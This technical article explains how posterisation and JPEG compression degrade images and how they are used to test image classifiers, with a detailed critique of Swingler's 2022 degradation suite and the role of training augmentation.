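# Posterisation and JPEG compression as stand-ins for poor sensors and lossy storage in tests of image classifiers

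## How posterisation and JPEG compression degrade an image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label for it, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks that learn from large collections of clean photographs, but people also use them on pictures from cheap cameras, old archives and slow connections. A common way to test how well they handle such pictures is to degrade clean photographs in software and record how fast accuracy falls. Posterisation and JPEG compression are two of the simplest ways to degrade them. Posterisation, used as a stand-in for poor sensors, reduces each colour channel to a small number of levels, so that smooth gradations become flat steps. JPEG, the format in which most digital cameras save photographs, makes files smaller by rounding away detail that the eye is poor at seeing, and it rounds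 away much more at low quality settings. Testers use it as a stand-in for lossy storage, meaning storage that does not keep the picture exactly.

### From light to label

A digital picture is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). The bit depth is the number of bits used to store each of these numbers. Ordinary pictures have a bit depth of 8, which gives 256 levels per channel (0 to 255) and about 16.8 million possible colours.

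A lens focuses the scene on a sensor. Each of the sensor's light-sensitive cells sits behind a red, green or blue filter and builds up a charge, which an analogue-to-digital converter turns into a whole number, commonly of 10 to 14 bits. The image signal processor (ISP) then turns these readings into a viewable picture. It estimates the two colours that each cell did not measure, corrects the colour balance, suppresses noise, sharpens edges, applies a brightness curve suited to the eye and rounds the result to 8 bits. The camera saves the picture as a compressed file. Another program later decodes the file, shrinks the picture to the size the classifier expects, often 224 by 224 pixels, and passes it on.

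An image loses colour levels at the converter and again when the ISP rounds to 8 bits. The converter rounds before the brightness curve is applied, so a coarse converter would not leave quite the even steps that posterisation makes in a finished picture. The image loses fine detail at almost every stage, through lens blur, the spacing of the sensor's cells, noise suppression, compression and, above all, the final shrinking. A 4000 by 3000 photograph has about 240 times as many pixels as the 224 by 224 picture that the classifier receives.

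The order of resizing and compression affects how much JPEG damage reaches the classifier. JPEG handles a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. If a camera compresses a large photograph and a program then shrinks it, each block ends up less than half a pixel wide, and most of its faults average out. If a tester shrinks the photograph first and then compresses it, the faults reach the classifier at full size. In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms*, Swingler (2022) resized first so that scaling would not soften the damage. This keeps the experiment clean but makes it harsher than storage in most archives would be.

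Similar-looking faults can arise at different points on this path. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, divide it into four stages: the environment; the sensor and optics; the ISP, renderer and codec (the software that compresses and decompresses the image); and transfer through the rest of the system. Their example is blur, which can come from an out-of-focus lens, a moving camera or an overly strong noise filter. The lens blurs according to distance, the movement blurs in one direction, and the filter often blurs everything evenly. A classifier that handles one kind of blur may fail on another.

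### What a corruption test is

A corruption is a software operation that degrades a clean test image without reference to the model under test, so the same degraded images can be used to test any number of models. The tester applies the corruption at a series of strengths to images with known labels, runs the classifier on every version and plots accuracy against strength to get the classifier's degradation profile. Adversarial images, by contrast, contain small changes designed to fool a particular network. Swingler also distinguishes the two by motive, since degraded images are meant to reflect natural variation in light, weather and image quality, without an attacker.

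Such tests are useful in practice because developers train and test their systems on high-quality images but cannot guarantee high quality in use, a problem that Dodge and Karam (2016) described early on in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*. Poor image quality is a common form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the images a model trained on and those it later receives. Dodge and Karam tested four networks on images degraded by blur, noise, reduced contrast, JPEG compression and compression with its successor format, JPEG 2000. The networks were most susceptible to blur and noise.

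Studying the same gap with real cameras would be slow, and the results would be hard to interpret. Photographing a thousand objects with a good camera and a bad one changes the lens, framing, colours, noise and compression all at once, and somebody has to label the new pictures. Applying posterisation or JPEG compression in software changes one thing and leaves the object, its position and its label as they were, so any drop in accuracy comes from that operation. The tester can also compare the degraded image with the original, pixel by pixel, to measure the damage.

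The usual measure of that damage is PSNR, peak signal-to-noise ratio. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average over all pixels of the squared difference between the degraded value and the original one:

PSNR = 10 log10(255² / MSE) decibels.

A higher PSNR means the degraded image is closer to the original. If every value is off by 10, PSNR is 28.1 dB, and halving all errors adds about 6 dB. Severity levels in corruption benchmarks are numbered steps of strength, but they are not comparable because whoever wrote each operator decided what the numbers mean. Becker and colleagues therefore use PSNR and two other measures. They show two widely used operators, both named "Gaussian Blur" and both running from 1 to 5, whose steps match neither visually nor in measured distortion. They treat PSNR as a description of the damage and do not claim that it predicts how hard the image has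 become to recognise.

Software cannot ensure that simulated faults resemble real ones. Swingler describes his two operators as ways to "investigate the effects of poor quality sensors or storage compression". Knowing exactly what they compute helps in judging whether they reproduce those effects.

### Posterisation

Let b be the number of levels per channel. Posterisation divides the range from 0 to 255 into b bins of width w = 255/b, finds the bin in which a channel value falls, and replaces the value with a single number that stands for the whole bin. It treats red, green and blue separately, so the picture can contain at most b³ colours. With the bins numbered i = 0, 1, … b − 1 from the dark end, there are three common choices for the replacement value:

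- upper-edge rounding, (i + 1)w, which is the formula Swingler uses;
- middle rounding, (i + ½)w;
- bit dropping, which sets the lowest bits of the 8-bit number to zero and so lands on the lower edge of the bin.

The common software libraries posterise by dropping bits. *ImageOps posterize*, a guide to that function in the Python imaging library Pillow, defines its one setting as the number of bits to keep per channel, from 1 to 8. PyTorch's *posterize*, the equivalent in a widely used neural-network toolkit, has the same definition but also accepts 0, which turns the whole image black. Keeping k bits gives 2 to the power k levels, so these functions can produce 4 or 8 levels but not 5, 6 or 7, whereas the two formulas work for any b.

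The choice of rounding changes the brightness of the whole picture. If the original values are spread evenly across each bin, they lie w/2 below its upper edge on average, so upper-edge rounding brightens the image by an average of w/2. With two levels, w is 127.5 and the shift is about +64, a quarter of the full range. The only values left are 127.5 and 255, so black becomes mid-grey. Bit dropping darkens the image instead. With one bit kept, the values are 0 and 128, the picture darkens by about 64, and white becomes mid-grey. Middle rounding leaves the average unchanged.

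The pixel error follows from the same assumption. Under middle rounding the error lies evenly between −w/2 and +w/2, and its mean square is w²/12. Putting that into the PSNR formula gives

PSNR = 10 log10(12b²) = 10.8 + 20 log10(b) dB.

Under upper-edge rounding, the error is spread evenly between 0 and w. Its mean square is w²/3, four times as large, so PSNR is 6 dB lower at every b. Bit dropping produces nearly the same error with the opposite sign.

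| Levels per channel | Possible colours | Mean shift, upper edge | Mean shift, bit dropping | PSNR, middle | PSNR, upper edge | PSNR, bit dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32,768 | +4.0 | −3.5 | 40.9 dB | 34.9 dB | 35.7 dB |
| 16 | 4,096 | +8.0 | −7.5 | 34.9 dB | 28.9 dB | 29.2 dB |
| 8 | 512 | +15.9 | −15.5 | 28.9 dB | 22.8 dB | 23.0 dB |
| 4 | 64 | +31.9 | −31.5 | 22.8 dB | 16.8 dB | 16.9 dB |
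| 2 | 8 | +63.8 | −63.5 | 16.8 dB | 10.8 dB | 10.8 dB |

Real photographs do not spread their values evenly, so results for a single picture can differ greatly from the table. At eight levels, a night scene whose values all lie below 30 turns uniform dark grey with upper-edge rounding and solid black with bit dropping. The table still shows that two testers who both report "eight levels" may differ by 6 dB in pixel error and by more than 30 levels in average brightness. A classifier that fails under upper-edge rounding at very few levels may be failing because the picture is too bright.

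What posterisation does to the content of an image shows in a single row of pixels. Take one channel of a row that crosses a patch of sky, brightening slowly by 2 levels per pixel, and then meets a dark roof. At eight levels the three rules give the following (rounded to whole numbers):

| | Sky | Sky | Sky | Sky | Sky | Sky | Sky | Sky | Roof | Roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
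| Original | 152 | 154 | 156 | 158 | 160 | 162 | 164 | 166 | 40 | 42 |
| Upper edge | 159 | 159 | 159 | 159 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 191 | 64 | 64 |
| Middle | 143 | 143 | 143 | 143 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 48 | 48 |
| Bit dropping | 128 | 128 | 128 | 128 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 32 | 32 |

In the middle of the sky, where the original rises by 2, every posterised row jumps by 32. This is banding, the visible steps that appear when a smooth gradient has too few levels. The step is a false edge because nothing in the scene lies there, but a network that detects edges cannot easily distinguish it from a real one. The roof line is almost unchanged. The original drops by 126 there, and the posterised rows drop by 127 or 128 at the same pixel.

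Posterisation generally preserves strong outlines, because two neighbouring pixel values that differ by more than the bin width w always land in different bins. If they differ by a smaller amount d, the chance that a bin boundary falls between them is d/w. The difference then grows to w if a boundary does fall there, and disappears otherwise. For example, posterising to eight levels gives bins 32 values wide, so a grey bird 8 values darker than the sky around it has about a one in four chance of remaining visible, and if it does, it differs from the sky by 32. Faint texture therefore disappears in some places and is exaggerated in others.

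Posterisation also shifts colours, because each channel crosses its boundaries at different places. In a sky gradient, blue may step at one pixel and green a few pixels later, leaving a thin band of slightly wrong hue between them. With two levels per channel and upper-edge rounding, a dull blue (red 100, green 150, blue 200) becomes a pale cyan (128, 255, 255). Much of this shift comes from fixing the levels in advance. A network named ColorCNN instead fits the palette to each image, so it can choose its few colours to suit that image.

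### How JPEG encodes a picture

JPEG is named after the Joint Photographic Experts Group, the committee that designed it around 1990. It exploits the eye's poor perception of fine colour detail and of the exact strength of fine texture. The standard, issued jointly by ISO and the telecommunications body CCITT (1992), limits baseline JPEG, the commonly used version, to 8-bit samples. A photograph is therefore reduced to 256 levels per channel before compression begins.

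JPEG compression first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels. Brightness is a weighted sum, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The two colour channels record how much the pixel's blue and red values differ from its brightness.

The encoder next applies chroma subsampling, which stores colour information at lower resolution than brightness. In the usual setting, every square of four pixels shares one pair of colour values, so it takes six numbers to store instead of twelve, which halves the data before the main step begins.

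The encoder splits each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 samples and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the range is centred on zero. Because of the subsampling, each colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original picture.

It then applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites the 64 values of a block as a mixture of 64 fixed wave patterns. The strength of each pattern is a DCT coefficient. For the value f(x, y) at column x and row y, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, both running from 0 to 7, is

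F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16),

where the sum runs over all 64 positions, C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. F(0, 0) belongs to the pattern with no waves at all and equals eight times the block's average. F(7, 7) belongs to the finest pattern, close to a checkerboard of single pixels. Up to this point the transform has lost nothing, and running it backwards would restore the block.

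JPEG deliberately discards information during quantisation. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number. A quantisation table holds the 64 step sizes, which are small for coarse patterns and large for fine ones. Any coefficient smaller in magnitude than half its step size becomes zero. In most blocks of most photographs, this removes the majority of fine patterns.

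The last step is lossless coding. The encoder reads the 64 whole numbers in a zigzag from coarse to fine detail, which groups the zeros into long runs, and packs them with a code that gives frequent symbols short bit strings.

The decoder reverses these steps as far as possible. It multiplies each stored number by its step size, runs the transform backwards, spreads the colour values over their four pixels and converts the result to red, green and blue. Testers who use JPEG as a corruption encode and decode the image in one go (Swingler does this in memory with two OpenCV functions), so the classifier receives ordinary 8-bit pixels rather than the JPEG file. JPEG changes the values of those pixels but still allows all 256 levels.

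### The quality setting

Users steer the rounding with a quality setting, a number from 1 to 100 in libjpeg, the free library of the Independent JPEG Group on which a great deal of other software builds. The rule stands in Debian's *jcparam.c*, a copy of the library's source file that the operating system Debian distributes. The library starts from a standard table and multiplies it by a percentage S that depends on the quality Q:

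S = 5000/Q for Q below 50, and S = 200 − 2Q from 50 upwards.

Each step size is the standard one multiplied by S/100, rounded, and limited to the range 1 to 255. At quality 50, S is 100, so the standard tables apply unchanged. The brightness table has a step of 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest, and its entries range from 10 to 121. The colour table is coarser, with 51 of its 64 entries equal to 99.

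| Quality | S | Step, lowest frequency | Step, highest frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| 75 (the default) | 50 | 8 | 50 |
| 50 | 100 | 16 | 99 |
| 25 | 200 | 32 | 198 |
| 10 | 500 | 80 | 255 |
| 2 | 2500 | 255 | 255 |

Lowering the quality setting by one point does far more damage at low settings than at high ones. Going from 30 to 29 raises S by less than 4%, while going from 3 to 2 raises it by half. Quantisation steps are also capped at 255, and the step for the highest frequency has already reached that cap at quality 10. Below that setting, almost all the additional damage falls on coarse patterns, whose steps can still grow. A sweep down to very low settings therefore removes texture first and shapes later.

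To illustrate the rounding, suppose a block of brightness values has an average of 151 and a very fine texture that alternates between lighter and darker from pixel to pixel, so that two neighbouring pixels at the centre have values of 167 and 135. Only two of the block's coefficients are not close to zero. The lowest-frequency coefficient is 8 × (151 − 128) = 184, and the highest-frequency coefficient is 65.

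| Quality | 184 becomes | Block average after decoding | 65 becomes | Two central neighbours after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 61 × 3 = 183 | 150.9 | 3 × 20 = 60 | 165 and 136 |
| 25 | 6 × 32 = 192 | 152 | 0 × 198 = 0 | 152 and 152 |
| 10 | 2 × 80 = 160 | 148 | 0 × 255 = 0 | 148 and 148 |

At quality 90, the texture is slightly weaker, but not noticeably. At quality 25, the texture is gone and the average is off by one level, and at quality 10 the average is off by three. A texture this fine must vary by about 2 levels either side of the average to survive at quality 90, 24 levels at quality 25 and 31 levels at quality 10. Brick, fur and grass at a distance rarely vary that much.

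JPEG compression loses information even at the top quality setting, 100. All quantisation step sizes are then 1, but the encoder still rounds each coefficient to a whole number and, by libjpeg's default, halves the colour resolution in both directions. *SFLD* (2025), a paper on detecting AI-generated pictures, also notes that compression at quality 100 does not give back the same image.

### Blocking, ringing and colour bleeding

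JPEG rounds each block without regard to its neighbours, which can make the 8 by 8 grid visible in the picture. This effect is called blocking. In a sky that brightens by one level per pixel, the coefficient that describes the slope within a block is about 18. At quality 25 the rounding step is 22, so the coefficient rounds to 22 and the slope becomes slightly too steep. At quality 10 the step is 55, so the coefficient rounds to zero and the block becomes flat. The averages of neighbouring blocks should differ by 8 levels, but at quality 10 they can only change in steps of 10, so some neighbours come out equal and others 10 levels apart. The result is a kind of banding, except that the false edges follow the grid instead of the contours of the light.

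Ringing appears beside sharp edges. An abrupt jump is built from many wave patterns, including fine ones, and when some of these are missing or inaccurate, the rest no longer cancel out on either side of the edge. The following rows come from a block with a vertical edge down the middle, with values of 78 on the left and 178 on the right, so every row of the block is the same. The last line shows the row posterised to eight levels with middle rounding.

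| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78 | 78 | 78 | 78 | 178 | 178 | 178 | 178 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 78 | 79 | 78 | 78 | 178 | 178 | 177 | 178 |
| JPEG, quality 25 | 82 | 74 | 86 | 70 | 186 | 170 | 182 | 174 |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 85 | 66 | 62 | 99 | 157 | 194 | 190 | 171 |
| Posterised, 8 levels | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 |

At JPEG quality 25 the edge is a little steeper than before, but ripples of up to 8 levels run through previously flat areas. At quality 10 the two finest of the four waves that make up the edge are gone. The jump at the centre has shrunk from 100 to 58, with dark and bright fringes on either side. Posterisation leaves a jump of 95 in the right place and no fringes.

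Colour bleeding is the spread of colour across an outline. If a red line one pixel wide runs across grey, each two-by-two square of pixels along it is half red and half grey, so subsampling makes the red two pixels wide and half as strong. The coarse quantisation table for colour then rounds most of the remaining fine colour detail to zero, over areas of 16 by 16 pixels. The brightness channel keeps the line sharp, and the picture looks passable to a person until the quality setting is quite low.

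*Quantitative Assessment of the Impact of Lossy JPEG Compression on Deep Learning* (2022) measured how chroma subsampling, quantisation and rounding each affect a classifier. Subsampling or quantisation alone preserved the model's accuracy, but the two together reduced it by 6%. If that holds more widely, classifiers can partly make up for the loss of fine colour detail by using fine brightness detail, and vice versa, so a test that removes both will reduce accuracy by more than the two separate losses combined.

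### Why a quality number needs an encoder's name

The standard does not require these step sizes. An annex (ISO/IEC, 1993) gives the familiar tables as "examples only", based on experiments on what viewers could just see, which may not suit a particular application. Many makers of cameras and software chose their own.

The quality scale has even less official standing, because it is defined by libjpeg and not by the standard. *What are good "quality" settings for JPEG?* (2007), a repost of Independent JPEG Group advice from the 1990s, calls the scale arbitrary and compares it with others of the time. Apple's 50 was about the same as libjpeg's 80, and in Paint Shop Pro lower numbers meant better pictures. Adobe Photoshop later had a scale ending at 12. *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007), by a developer of the image editor GIMP, finds that Photoshop's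 12 corresponds to at most 98 in GIMP, with colour at full resolution. Two files of equal nominal quality can therefore differ in their step sizes, their colour resolution or both. Decoders also vary a little, since the standard allows small differences in the arithmetic of the transform. A result such as "accuracy falls at quality 20" is ambiguous unless the encoder and its subsampling are also given.

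Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, observed that almost every image classification dataset consists of JPEG files. The "clean" test images and the classifier's training images have therefore usually been compressed once already. A JPEG corruption test measures the effect of a second, generally much harsher compression on a network trained on mildly compressed images. Posterisation is less familiar to the network, because hardly any training photographs have as few as eight levels per channel.

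### Coarser values or less detail

Posterisation and JPEG compression can produce similar pixel error even though the resulting images look clearly different. *Classifying degraded images over various levels of degradation* (2020) reports the PSNR of JPEG on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, as 33.7 dB at quality 90, 28.3 dB at quality 50 and 23.3 dB at quality 10. Posterisation with middle rounding comes within about 1 dB of these values at 16, 8 and 4 levels respectively. This match is specific to tiny images, because larger photographs change more slowly from pixel to pixel and usually degrade less under JPEG.

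Posterisation computes each new pixel value from that pixel's old value alone. It makes values coarser and adds sharp edges that were not in the original, but it leaves everything in its place. JPEG computes a pixel's new brightness from all 64 pixels of its block, and its colour from a wider area. It mostly removes fine colour detail and high-frequency detail, meaning content that changes over a few pixels, and it preserves smooth shading well until the quality setting is very low. Posterisation should therefore harm a classifier that relies on subtle gradations of tone more than JPEG does, and the reverse should hold for a classifier that relies on fine texture.

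That prediction is most reliable at moderate strengths. At JPEG quality 2, the quantisation step for a block's average is 255, which corresponds to a brightness step of 255/8, or about 32 levels. JPEG then rounds each block's average about as coarsely as posterisation to eight levels rounds each pixel, so at very low quality it coarsens values as well as removing detail.

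## The Stirling test suite: both operators at thirty levels

Kevin Swingler of the University of Stirling presented his suite of degradation operators at a conference in Malta in October 2022. He argued that developers should report how fast a classifier fails as images get worse, as well as how accurate it is on clean ones. He tested three convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across a picture to pick out edges, textures and, in later layers, parts of objects. ResNet50 and InceptionV3 come from 2016 papers and EfficientNetB0 from a 2019 paper, so the networks were already ageing when he tested them and are now of historical interest. They are still useful for working out what the two operators measure, because anyone can download them and repeat the test.

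### How the test works

Swingler used the networks from the software library Keras without further training. They had already been trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Keras lists similar accuracies for the three on ImageNet's separate validation photographs: 74.9% for ResNet50, 77.1% for EfficientNetB0 and 77.9% for InceptionV3. Swingler tested them on 590 photographs from the ImageNet training set, all of which ResNet50 labelled correctly. He resized the photographs before degrading them.

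By Swingler's count, the suite has fourteen operators with thirty levels each. Some draw thin lines or small black boxes on the picture. Others blur it, swap pixels, replace pixels with random colours, or fade it towards black, white or grey. One, included for comparison, is an adversarial attack that uses the network's gradients to find the most damaging change. Swingler set the strength of each operator by experiment, aiming for an accuracy near zero at level 30. Levels are therefore not comparable between operators, and the steepness of a curve depends partly on his choice of step. Comparing two networks under the same operator is safer.

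Posterisation starts at 32 levels per channel and drops by one at each step until it reaches 2. JPEG compression uses the same numbers as its quality settings. That makes 31 settings for thirty levels, so either the sweep skips one or the first counts as level 0. The steps in both sweeps are uneven because the coarseness of the rounding is inversely proportional to the setting.

| Steps from the start | Setting | Posterisation: bin width | JPEG: multiplier of the standard tables | JPEG: brightness step, lowest frequency |
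|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 8.0 | 1.6 | 25 |
| 8 | 24 | 10.6 | 2.1 | 33 |
| 16 | 16 | 15.9 | 3.1 | 50 |
| 24 | 8 | 31.9 | 6.3 | 100 |
| 28 | 4 | 63.8 | 12.5 | 200 |
| 30 | 2 | 127.5 | 25 | 255 |

Coarseness doubles over the first sixteen steps and increases eightfold over the last fourteen. If a curve stays nearly flat for twenty levels and then drops sharply, this spacing may explain the shape, rather than a sudden failure in the network. The JPEG sweep also starts far below libjpeg's default quality of 75, so it tests severe compression and its results don't apply to photographs saved at ordinary settings.

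### Three degradation profiles

Swingler records three measures at every level, so each network has three profiles per operator:

- The accuracy profile is the share of the 590 images that the network labels correctly.
- The rank profile is the average position of the correct label when the network's 1,000 labels are sorted by probability. The top label has rank 0, and guessing would give an average of about 500.
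- The probability profile is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

Rank separates near misses from complete failures. Suppose two networks each get half the images right. If the correct label comes second in all of the first network's errors, its average rank is 0.5. If the second network's errors are no better than guesses, its average rank is about 250. The first network could still be useful in a system that uses context to choose among the top few labels, which is one of Swingler's reasons for using the measure. However, a few images with a rank of several hundred can outweigh many near misses in the average.

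The probability profile can reveal damage before any label changes. If the correct label's probability falls from 95% to 55%, the label still ranks first, but by a much smaller margin. Networks differ in confidence even on clean images, so it is better to compare each network with its own clean-image baseline than with other networks.

InceptionV3 was the most robust network on all three measures when averaged over all fourteen operators. Most of these operators alter individual pixels or small areas. EfficientNetB0 did best under posterisation, so a suite with more colour operators might have ranked the networks differently.

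### What it took to halve accuracy

For each network, Swingler tabulates how severe each degradation had to be before accuracy fell to 50%. A selection follows, with the posterisation and JPEG entries as he printed them.

| Degradation | ResNet50 | EfficientNetB0 | InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small black boxes | 90 (3% of pixels) | 224 (8%) | 176 (7%) |
| Black lines, one pixel wide | 6 | 10 | 13 |
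| Pixels replaced with random colours | 8% | 16% | 24% |
| Repeats of a 5 by 5 pixel blur | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Fade to white: average pixel value | 151 to 250 | 151 to 253 | 151 to 253 |
| Posterisation | 151 colours | 8 colours | 85 colours |
| JPEG compression | 135 colours | 25 colours | 23 colours |

Black boxes two to five pixels across, covering 3% of the picture, halved ResNet50's accuracy. Posterisation changes nearly every pixel, but EfficientNetB0 still classified 55% of the images correctly at eight colours. Fading to grey did even less harm. It removes a tenth of the remaining colour saturation at each level, leaving about 4% after thirty levels, and all three networks were still around 80% accurate. Swingler concluded that the networks were robust to changes in the colour palette but fragile when small numbers of pixels changed.

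The contrast makes sense because the operators affect outlines differently. A box or a line adds a strong, sharp edge where the scene has none, and it can cover a detail the network uses. Fading to grey keeps every edge that involves a difference in brightness. Posterisation lies between the two, since it keeps strong outlines but adds false edges in smooth areas. The share of pixels changed ignores the size and position of each change, so it is a poor guide to how much an operator disturbs a network.

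### What the colour counts mean

Swingler's table lists eight colours as the point where EfficientNetB0's accuracy reaches 50%, but his text gives the accuracy there as 55%. Eight (2³) is the most colours that two levels per channel allow, and two levels is the last setting in the sweep. The two figures could be reconciled if accuracy never fell below 50% and the table records the last setting instead.

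The other two numbers, 151 and 85, are not cubes, so they cannot be palette sizes of this kind. They are probably counts of the colours present in a posterised picture, which are fewer than the b³ available because red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. If so, a picture with 151 colours must have at least six levels per channel, because five allow at most 125, and a picture with 85 must have at least five, because four allow at most 64. If photographs used about a third of the available colours, 151 would correspond to seven or eight levels and 85 to six or seven.

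Even this reading is uncertain for ResNet50. The tables also give 151 as the average pixel value before fading, so the entry for posterisation may be a copying error. An average of 151 is itself odd, because the ImageNet average is about 115 and a random sample of 590 photographs should not be so much brighter. Perhaps some of the figures describe a single example picture. The paper has other slips, such as giving the number of steps the adversarial attack needed against EfficientNetB0 as 4 in the text and 5 in the table.

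If the count is right, though, it weakens the conclusion that the networks are robust to palette changes. ResNet50 lost about 20 percentage points when nearly all colour disappeared, but it lost 50 at a posterisation setting that still left six or more levels per channel. Greyscale pictures keep 256 shades of brightness, while posterised ones keep the broad hues but lose the gradations. ResNet50 therefore seems to have been hurt more by the loss of smooth tone, or by the false edges, than by the loss of hue. The phrase "151 colours" makes the posterised picture sound poorer than it was, because an ordinary 8-bit picture has millions of possible colours. "Six levels per channel" sounds much less drastic.

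Colour counts don't help with JPEG, because a decoded picture of this size usually has hundreds or thousands of colours. The printed numbers can't all be quality settings either, since 135 is outside the scale. The entries for the other two networks, 25 for EfficientNetB0 and 23 for InceptionV3, are within the sweep but could be either quality settings or level numbers. If they are quality settings, InceptionV3 was slightly more robust, because it lasted to a lower quality. If they are level numbers, they correspond to qualities of about 7 and 9, and EfficientNetB0 was more robust. Readers can instead get the quality at which accuracy halves from Swingler's plotted curves, or by rerunning the experiment with the code, for which he gives a GitHub address.

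### How much of the damage is brightness?

Swingler's posterisation rounds each pixel value up to the top edge of its band. This brightens the picture as well as making its values coarser, so the fall in accuracy combines both effects. At six to eight levels, the picture brightens by an average of about 16 to 21 points on the 255-point scale.

The suite contains a control for brightness, the fade to white, which multiplies all pixel values by 1.1 at each level. It halved accuracy only when the average value reached 250 or more and the picture was almost blank, so a brightness shift of about 20 is unlikely to have halved ResNet50's accuracy on its own. The control is only partial because multiplication leaves black pixels black, whereas upper-edge rounding brightens them, to as much as mid-grey when there are two levels per channel. EfficientNetB0 therefore scored 55% under a harsher operation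 than "two levels per channel" suggests, and it might have scored higher with middle rounding.

Repeating the sweep with middle rounding would separate the two effects. Any remaining loss would come from coarser values and false edges, which a test of low bit depth is supposed to measure.

### A sample chosen by one of the contestants

Swingler describes all three networks as starting at 100% accuracy, but his selection of images guarantees that only for ResNet50. The other two must have misclassified some of the 590 images before any degradation, so a smaller drop in accuracy would bring them to 50%. This favours ResNet50 in a comparison of thresholds. ResNet50 still reached 50% soonest under most operators, so a neutral sample would probably have put it further behind.

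The sample also makes all three networks look more accurate than they would be in use, because they had trained on these photographs. On new photographs with no degradation, they would get nearly a quarter wrong, going by the Keras figures. The sample size matters less. With 590 images, the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 4 percentage points either way, which is much too small to explain the gap between EfficientNetB0 and ResNet50 under posterisation.

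InceptionV3 may have been at a particular disadvantage, because it was designed for pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The number of small rectangles that one operator blurs per level equals the picture's height plus its width in pixels. The totals in all three tables (1,792, 896 and 5,824) are multiples of 448, or 224 + 224, so Swingler seems to have degraded pictures of 224 by 224 pixels for every network. Using one size made the comparison fairer in one respect, since a box or a JPEG block covered the same share of each picture, but it gave InceptionV3 less detail than it was designed to use.

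Swingler also writes that the degradations would not affect people's ability to recognise the object. He prints examples for readers to judge, but he did not test anyone. The examples make the claim plausible when the degradation is a few thin lines, but it is less obvious for a picture at JPEG quality 2. Comparing people with networks would require the same images, the same choice of labels and a limit on viewing time.

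### Posterised pictures in the training data

EfficientNetB0's training may explain its result under posterisation. Developers commonly use data augmentation, which means altering training photographs at random, for example by flipping or recolouring them, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) automated the choice of alterations. A neural network, the controller, proposes a policy of five pairs of operations, with a probability and a strength for each operation. A small classifier is trained on images altered in this way, and its accuracy on held-out images is fed back to the controller as the policy's score. After about 15,000 proposals, Cubuk and colleagues combined the five best policies into one with 25 pairs. A full-size network is then trained with one randomly chosen pair applied to each image. The controller's sixteen available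 operations include posterisation but not JPEG compression.

Swingler used the weights that Keras loads for EfficientNet by default. According to Fu (2020), in *Image classification via fine-tuning with EfficientNet*, these weights come from training with AutoAugment. AutoAugment posterises some training pictures, and ResNet50 and InceptionV3 predate it, so EfficientNetB0 was probably the only one of the three models trained on posterised pictures.

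How strongly those pictures were posterised depends on the version of AutoAugment. *Deep AutoAugment* (2022) lists the standard range as 4 to 8 bits per channel, which is 16 to 256 levels. The code in *AutoAugment, RandAugment, AugMix, and 3-Augment for PyTorch* (Wightman, 2019) reproduces two ImageNet policies. The one from the AutoAugment paper includes posterisation in four of its 25 pairs, but never keeps fewer than 6 bits, or 64 levels. That is milder than anything in Swingler's sweep and would have been poor preparation for it.

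The other policy comes from Google's training code for EfficientNet, where posterisation keeps only 0 to 4 bits. Two of the policy's 25 pairs include posterisation. One keeps 2 bits, or four levels per channel, with a probability of 0.4. The other keeps no bits, with a probability of 0.8, which turns the picture black, as Wightman points out in a comment. If EfficientNetB0 trained with this policy, 0.4/25 = 1.6% of its training images had four levels per channel, or about 19,000 photographs in each pass through ImageNet, and another 3.2% were black. The four-level photographs were darker than Swingler's because the operation drops bits, but at four levels both operators produce false edges in practically the same places.

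Neither Swingler nor Cubuk and colleagues tested whether this practice helped EfficientNetB0, so the idea that it did is an inference. The results fit it fairly well. EfficientNetB0 did worse than InceptionV3 with lines, blur, random noise and swapped pixels, and clearly beat it only with black boxes and posterisation. But AutoAugment also trains networks on several other colour changes, such as spreading an image's brightness values evenly over the full range or inverting all values above a threshold. Those could have taught a general tolerance of altered tones without posterisation, and the network's design may matter too. A direct test would run the same posterisation sweep on EfficientNetB0 weights trained with and without AutoAugment, both of which Google released in 2019.

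AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a later augmentation method, also uses posterisation. It makes three altered copies of a photograph, each by a chain of one to three random operations, blends them with random weights, and then blends the result with the original. A penalty added in training pushes the network to give similar probabilities for the original and for two such mixtures. The blending weakens posterisation. For example, averaging a posterised sky with steps of 32 equally with the original reduces the steps to 16 and restores half of the smooth gradient. AugMix therefore trains networks on many pictures with weakened posterisation and few that are fully posterised.

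Hendrycks and colleagues tested their network on ImageNet-C, a benchmark with fifteen corruptions, and removed from training any operations that overlapped with it, such as changes of contrast and brightness. They kept posterisation because ImageNet-C does not include it. JPEG compression is in the benchmark and was never used in training, yet the network's error under it fell from 80% to 69% of that of AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. This is evidence that the robustness carries over to an unfamiliar fault. A good score under posterisation would be weaker evidence, because training had included that operation.

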